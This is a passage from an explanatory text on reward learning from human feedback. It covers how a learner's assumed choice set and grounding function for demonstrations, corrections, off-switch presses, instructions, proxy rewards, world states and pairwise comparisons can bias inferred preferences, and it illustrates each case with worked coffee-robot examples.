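Drawing on older research in psychology, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who judge language models' answers often form their preferences while doing so, and that irrelevant alternatives can influence the result. They found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement about whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of annotators can change the results substantially, but it doesn't measure decoy or compromise effects. Measuring those would require menus of at least three answers, and most preference data for language models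 come from comparisons of two.

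## Where the choice set comes from in each type of feedback

Most of the examples so far have involved demonstrations or purchases, but people also give feedback by pushing a robot's arm, switching the robot off, giving it instructions, writing reward functions for it and rating its behaviour. For each type of feedback, the learner has to assume a choice set and a grounding function ψ. The table describes in plain words the ones that Jeon and colleagues worked out, and its last column gives the mistake that a designer is most likely to make. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, so much of that column is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

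| Feedback | Assumed choice set | What each option stands for | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every movement | The movement itself | The person lacks the skill or the controls for some movements |
| Physical correction | Every change to the joint angles | The planned movement, bent to fit the push | The person can't adjust every joint |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stop and stay still, or carry on | The person didn't notice the problem or couldn't reach the switch |
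| Instruction | Every relevant sentence | All movements that fit the sentence, equally likely | The speaker didn't know or think of some sentences |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does with it in training | The designer's tools couldn't express some reward functions |
| State of the world | Every state the person could have left behind | All the pasts that lead to that state | The robot assumes the wrong length of time |
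| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected | The robot guesses the expectation wrongly |
| Comparison | The two options shown | The options themselves | The person reads only part, wants neither or looks ahead |

### Demonstrations and corrections

Some of what a robot learns from a demonstration comes from the assumed choice set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal in a room with a rug. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal. When the person demonstrates a path, the robot also learns that reaching the goal is good, because its assumed set includes paths that never get there. But if people consider only paths that end at the goal, as the simulated person does in Freedman and colleagues' fifth gridworld, their demonstrations give no evidence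 about the goal either.

When a person pushes a moving arm, the robot measures the change in its joint angles at that moment, Δq. The assumed choice set contains every possible Δq. The grounding function turns each Δq into a whole movement, ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq, where ξ_R is the robot's planned movement and A⁻¹ spreads the change smoothly over the moments before and after the push.

Nobody can make every change in that set. An arm may have seven joints, and someone with one hand on it can't turn the wrist and lift the elbow separately. Suppose the coffee robot's planned movement would keep 1/4 of the coffee in the cup, and the user's push raises the amount to 1/2. If the user could only leave the arm alone or raise the level to 1/2, then, as in the earlier demonstration, the posterior for "keep" should be 0.73, but a robot that assumes all five levels were possible stays at 0.50.

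Jeon and colleagues also describe a simpler model, called improvement, in which the robot compares the new movement only with the one it had planned. This gives 0.73 without any guess about the person's other options, and both movements were available. But the robot updates only after a push, so it always treats the new movement as the person's choice, even when the person bumped the arm by accident. The guarantee for partial lists of real options doesn't apply here, because the set depends on what the person did.

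Jeon and colleagues point out that people may also weigh the result against their own effort. A user might stop pushing at 1/2 because the arm is heavy, and a robot that ignores that effort could infer that the user wanted half a cup.

### The off switch

The off switch's choice set has only two options, but it can still be wrong because doing nothing also counts as a choice. Suppose the robot is tilting the cup. If it stops, 3/4 of the coffee will remain, and if it carries on, only 1/4 will. With β = 4 and equal priors, pressing the switch raises the posterior for "keep" to 0.88. Not pressing it lowers the posterior to 0.12, because the robot assumes that the user saw the spill and let it continue.

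If the user was in another room, doing nothing was their only option, so the posterior should stay at 0.50. A robot that assigns a 50% probability to the user having noticed computes a posterior of 0.37.

The mistake matters only when nobody presses the switch. Someone who presses it on purpose had both options, so the two-option set is right. The chance that the user noticed multiplies the probability of a press equally under both rewards, so it cancels and the posterior is 0.88 regardless. A designer could therefore let the robot learn from every press, but learn from inaction only when it has evidence that somebody was watching. The robot would lose some information, because people who are content with its behaviour mostly do nothing.

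### Instructions

Jeon and colleagues state that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard three-step account of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

1. A literal listener treats every behaviour that fits the sentence as equally likely. This is the grounding function.
2. A speaker chooses a sentence by considering how the literal listener would respond. This is the Boltzmann choice formula.
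3. A pragmatic listener hears the sentence and works backwards to what the speaker wants. This is Bayes' rule.

In the linguistic version, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes it, the speaker wants to convey a meaning, whereas in reward inference the speaker wants good behaviour. The two models agree if the reward of the resulting behaviour measures the speaker's success.

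The meaning of a sentence can depend on what else the speaker could have said. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to stay where it was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example "some of the apples are red", which listeners usually take to mean that not all of them are. This conclusion, which linguists call an implicature, depends on the speaker having been able to say "all".

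A robot with the wrong list of sentences can draw a false implicature. Suppose a user tells the coffee robot, "Keep some coffee in the cup." The robot thinks the user is equally likely to want the cup as full as possible (r = u) or half full, to leave room for milk (r = 1 − 2|u − 1/2|). The instruction fits every level from 1/4 to 1, so its average reward is 0.625 if the user wants a full cup and 0.5 if the user wants half. "Keep it all" would earn 1 and 0 respectively, and "Pour it away" would earn 0 either way. With β = 4, the posterior depends on the list as follows.

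| Sentences the robot thinks the user could have said | Posterior for "as full as possible" |
|---|---|
| "Keep some" | 0.50 |
| "Keep some", "Pour it away" | 0.51 |
| "Keep some", "Pour it away", "Keep it all" | 0.19 |

If the user knew all three commands, 0.19 is right, because someone who wanted a full cup would probably have asked for one. But if the manual mentions only "Keep some" and "Pour it away", the user had no way to ask for a full cup, and the robot mistakes a gap in the manual for a preference. For a user who wants a full cup, this is a B2 error.

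Leaving sentences out has the opposite effect. If the robot's list has only one sentence, the robot learns nothing about the reward from hearing it, not even what the sentence literally means. For example, a robot that assumes a person can only say "Do not go into the water" gets no evidence from those words that the person dislikes the water.

### Reward functions as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function usually tests it in only a few training environments, and it may fail elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written function, which they call a proxy reward, as evidence of what the engineer wants. The assumed choice set contains every reward function the engineer might have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it produces in training.

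In one example, an engineer called Alice trains a robot on grass and dirt, and her reward function doesn't mention lava. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour, because there was no lava in training. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

This protection works only if the missing feature is absent from training. Suppose the engineer trains a coffee robot with full cups, writes a reward function that includes only speed, and the robot spills half the coffee. If the robot assumes that she could have added a penalty for spilling, which would have kept the cup full, it concludes that she chose a half-full cup over a full one, and the posterior for "keep" falls to 0.12. But her software may have no sensor for spilled coffee, in which case she couldn't have written the penalty and the posterior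 should be 0.50.

The denominator is also hard to compute, because the robot has to work out the behaviour that every possible reward function would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first uses a sample of reward functions. The second treats the engineer's reward function as a set of β demonstrations and sums over all trajectories. The second shortcut changes the choice set, because it includes many clumsy trajectories that no reward function would produce.

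*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the engineer's task easier by having them write a separate reward function for each training environment. The method assumes that the engineer writes each one independently, given what they want. But an engineer may well copy the previous function and adjust it, and so consider only a few nearby alternatives each time.

### The state of the world

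A robot can also learn from how people have left a room. If a fragile vase is still standing after someone has lived there for months, that person probably took care not to break it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers a reward from one such observation. The robot assumes that the person acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and considers every past that could have led to the present state. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice among possible states, and Freedman and colleagues limit the options to states the person could have reached in T steps.

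The assumed length of time, T, determines the choice set. Shah and colleagues varied T in small gridworlds while keeping the true length fixed. When T was too short, the robot did worse. One or two actions could have served many goals, so the robot stayed uncertain about the reward. This agrees with Jonnavittula and Losey's proof that leaving out real options makes a learner too cautious.

When T was too long, the robot still learned correctly what to avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that somebody cared about it. But it got worse at learning which tasks to do. In one world, the person had put two apples in a basket. If the robot assumed this had taken 100 steps, it concluded that the person didn't care much about apples, since they could have picked many more in that time.

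The classes of error explain the difference. Extra time adds states with broken vases, which are worse than the real state, so the error for vases is A2. It also adds states with fuller baskets, which are better, so the error for apples is B2. In a simplified example, a person can pick one apple every ten steps and picks two, each apple is worth +1 or −1, and β = 1. If the robot assumes 20 steps, two apples is the most the person could have picked, and the posterior probability that the person likes apples is 0.88. If it assumes 100 steps, two is well below five, the midpoint of the possible range, and the posterior falls to 0.002.

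The damage was milder in Shah and colleagues' tests. The robot combined the inferred reward with one its designer had specified, and with the wrong T it did only about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone. They warn that this result may be specific to their gridworlds. Real people make long plans, and a robot that sees only part of a plan might infer a bad reward.

When the robot knew the person's starting state, it could often detect the mistake, because nobody could have got from there to the present state in the assumed time. But knowing the starting state also led the robot to walk through a vase in one room. The vase stood far from any sensible route between the person's start and goal, so its survival was no evidence that the person had taken care to avoid it. A robot that considered every possible starting state avoided the vase.

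*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to more complex environments where the robot has a simulator, but still assumes a past of fixed length.

### Reward and punishment

Jeon and colleagues model a person who presses "good" or "bad" as choosing between two behaviors. "Good" stands for what the robot did, and "bad" stands for what the person had expected it to do. They don't treat the scores as literal rewards, because experiments have found that people judge a robot against their expectations.

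The robot never sees that expectation. Suppose it delivers a half-full cup and the user presses "bad". If the user expected 3/4, the posterior for "keep" should be 0.73, but a robot that guesses the user expected 1/4 will compute 0.27. The robot has the right number of options in both cases but may be wrong about what one of them stands for. The expectation can also change as the robot improves, so the same half-full cup might get "good" in the first week and "bad" in the second.

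### Comparisons between two answers

When a person compares two answers from a language model, the designer knows which two they saw, so the choice set is easier to get right than with demonstrations. But the person may have judged something other than the two complete answers.

An annotator who reads only the openings of two long answers is choosing between the openings. If the answer with the better opening contains a serious mistake on its second page, the learner will credit the whole answer, including the mistake. The choice set still has two options, but the grounding function should map each one to the part the annotator read.

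The annotator may also want neither answer. Suppose that 80 per cent of annotators would reject both answers if they could, 15 per cent would choose A and 5 per cent would choose B. If they have to pick one, and the logit model holds, they would choose A 75 per cent of the time. At β = 1, a learner correctly infers that A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, but it can't tell that most people would have rejected A. If "neither" is an option, the learner can also infer that A's reward is 1.7 lower than that of having neither. This provides the reference point that comparisons normally lack, although the designer still has to decide what "neither" means, such as asking again or giving up.

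Some recent projects let annotators reject both answers. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open set of human judgements, could indicate that neither answer was valid. They were supposed to do this only when both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, and to state a preference if both merely needed improvement. A learner therefore shouldn't conclude that an annotator who picked a winner was satisfied with it. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label doesn't distinguish annotators who rejected both answers from those who couldn't judge them.

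Ties are common when people can choose them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median share of ties was 11.4 per cent, but it rose to 21.1 per cent for pairs whose decisive votes were nearly even. Discarding ties can therefore exaggerate small differences. If 42 people choose A, 28 choose B and 30 call it a tie, A's share is 60 per cent when ties are discarded and 57 per cent when each tie counts as half a vote for each side. The study found that counting ties in other ways didn't make small differences easier to detect.

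It is unclear whether this matters much for training. *RENEW* (2026) compared leaving ties out with counting them as even splits and found small, inconsistent effects in three simulated puzzles. But the preferences in those puzzles came from a program that declared a tie only when two predictions were equally inaccurate. People may call a tie because they are tired or can't see the difference.

Finally, people may judge a clip or an answer by what they think would come next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and compares two short clips. Each step has a reward of −1. Clip A takes one step to the left and clip B takes two steps towards the treasure, so A has the higher reward within the clip, but most people would prefer B because it makes progress. Someone who believes that a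 robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, would prefer A.

Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways to score a clip.

- **Partial return** adds up the rewards within the clip. It ignores what people expect to happen next.
- **Cumulative advantage** measures how good each action was compared with the best one available. If the person has false beliefs about the environment, the learner can infer the wrong reward. In the treasure example, a learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around would conclude that the person values something on the left.
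- **Bootstrapped return** adds up the rewards within the clip and then adds V(s_T), the value that the person places on the state where the clip ends.

The learner estimates V along with the reward, so a false belief about the left edge can affect the estimate of V without distorting the estimate of the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers the person's preferences if a reward function can express them and the person compares clips by consistently imagining how each would continue. In simulations, the method recovered the reward from choices based on false beliefs. The same problem would arise if an annotator judged a language model's answer by where the conversation seemed to be heading, but the simulations didn't include that case.

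### Edits, replies and clicks

People who use a language model also give feedback when they edit its answers. A user could have left the answer alone, so the original and the edited version were both real options, and a learner can use the edit as a comparison between them. Treating the edited version as a demonstration instead assumes that the user preferred it to every other possible answer, when the user may have run out of time. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several algorithms for learning from edits and finds that none is always best. A simple combination of them worked best in the two domains tested.

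A written reply can contain more than one choice. A user who writes "That date is wrong, and now translate it into French" has rejected the date but not the use of English. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses a language model to split such replies into parts. The model then classifies each part by whether it should change the model's usual behaviour, change it only under certain conditions or change nothing.

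Clicks and likes are harder to interpret because the learner doesn't know which items a person noticed or why they clicked. Milli addressed this in her thesis with data from millions of Twitter users. She assumed that people choose rationally only when they use one strong signal, such as "don't show me this", and used that signal to learn how clicks, likes and replies relate to what people value. A person who hides a post has certainly seen it. But as with the off switch, the learner can't assume that someone who doesn't hide a post chose to leave it, because they may not have seen it or may not know that the button exists.

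### Choosing how to give feedback

A person who can both push a robot and switch it off also chooses between the two. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback i with probability

P(i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ · R_i),

where R_i is the average reward of the behaviour that the person would bring about with that type, and β₀ sets how reliably they pick the best type. They then choose a particular push or button press in the usual way. The robot multiplies the two probabilities.

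The experiment used a gridworld with lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so a sensible person switched the robot off. A robot that took into account the meta-choice, meaning the person's choice of which type of feedback to give, became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, and the robot learned that reaching the goal was important. Using the meta-choice lowered regret, and the benefit grew with β₀.

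The method assumes that the person knew about every type of feedback. Suppose the coffee robot is about to leave 1/4 of the coffee in the cup, and the user switches it off with 1/2 remaining. Taken alone, switching it off gives "keep" a posterior of 0.73. If the robot also assumes that the user could have corrected it and saved 3/4, the posterior drops to 0.41 with β₀ = 4, because someone who wanted to keep the coffee would probably have made the correction. But if nobody had told the user that the arm responds to pushes, the robot would be wrong to lower the posterior.

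Jeon and colleagues tested a related mistake, in which a robot assumes that a person chose deliberately between types of feedback when the choice was random. In simulation, a robot that made this mistake ended up with very different beliefs and high regret. When the simulated person's choice was even moderately deliberate, a wrong value of β₀ changed the robot's beliefs much less. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between types. Even a well-informed person might press a button because pushing a heavy robot arm is harder work.

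A designer can avoid the problem by asking for one type of feedback at a time. The person then doesn't choose which type to give (the meta-choice), so the robot can't learn from that choice.

### Offering a menu

The most direct way to know the choice set is to supply it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) does this for proxy rewards. The program gives an engineer a short menu of reward functions, and the engineer picks the one they judge to produce the best behaviour in training, rather than writing a reward function themselves.

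In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward function penalises price and stopovers, and in training it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice that she has forgotten overnight flights. The program then offers her two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the function that books the $8 flight reveals that she had left out a penalty for overnight flights.

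The program picks the menu whose answer it expects to reveal most about the true reward. Small menus help because they make people compare options that they would otherwise reject. Asking a person who makes no mistakes for the best of ten reward functions has only ten possible answers, but asking about pairs can reveal the whole ranking, which has more than 3.6 million possibilities. A small menu also keeps the denominator to a few terms. Because the program fixes the menu before the person answers, the learner doesn't need to correct for how the program chose it.

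In simulations, after as few as five questions, small random menus led to better behaviour in new environments than the full set of reward functions did. Large menus did better at first because they quickly identified the best behaviour in training. Menus that the program chose to be informative did better than random ones.

The extra work falls mainly on the person, who has to answer several questions instead of one. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that people can find it hard to say which of two very different bad behaviours is better. They simulated all the answers and made what they call an unrealistic assumption, that larger menus wouldn't make people less accurate. Choices from menus also can't reveal preferences about something that never occurs in training, such as lava.

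To make the questions easier, they also let the person adjust the weights of one or a few features while the others stayed fixed. These questions took more computing, up to a few seconds each. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the method but leaves them out because of performance problems.

A designer can combine menus, such as comparisons, with other types of feedback. In gridworld simulations, Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were more useful later, when the robot needed to refine its estimate of the reward. But each answer permanently ruled out some rewards, so a wrong choice set for an early demonstration could have eliminated the true reward. A robot that starts with demonstrations should therefore keep some probability on rewards that seem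 to conflict with them.

### Asking what else the person considered

Once a person has given feedback, the robot can ask about the alternatives. In the supermarket, it would only need to ask, "Did you see the other peanuts?" If the shopper says no, the robot removes the plain pack from the assumed set.

With more options, the robot has to ask about the bad ones as well as the good ones. Suppose it assumes the coffee user could have delivered any of the five levels, which gives "keep" a posterior of 0.50. It asks whether the user could have kept more than half, and the user says no. The posterior rises to 0.88, which is too high, because the robot still assumes the user could have delivered an empty cup. Asking only about better options therefore replaces a B2 error with an A2 error. The robot reaches the correct 0.73 only after it also asks about emptier cups.

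Asking people about their options takes time, and their answers may be wrong. They may not remember what they noticed, or may claim to have considered an option because admitting they missed it would seem careless. A user who has never tried to keep the cup fuller may not know whether they could. Asking can also change later choices, since a shopper who hears about the plain pack will probably look for it next time. That makes the next purchase easier to interpret but doesn't show what the shopper noticed on earlier trips.
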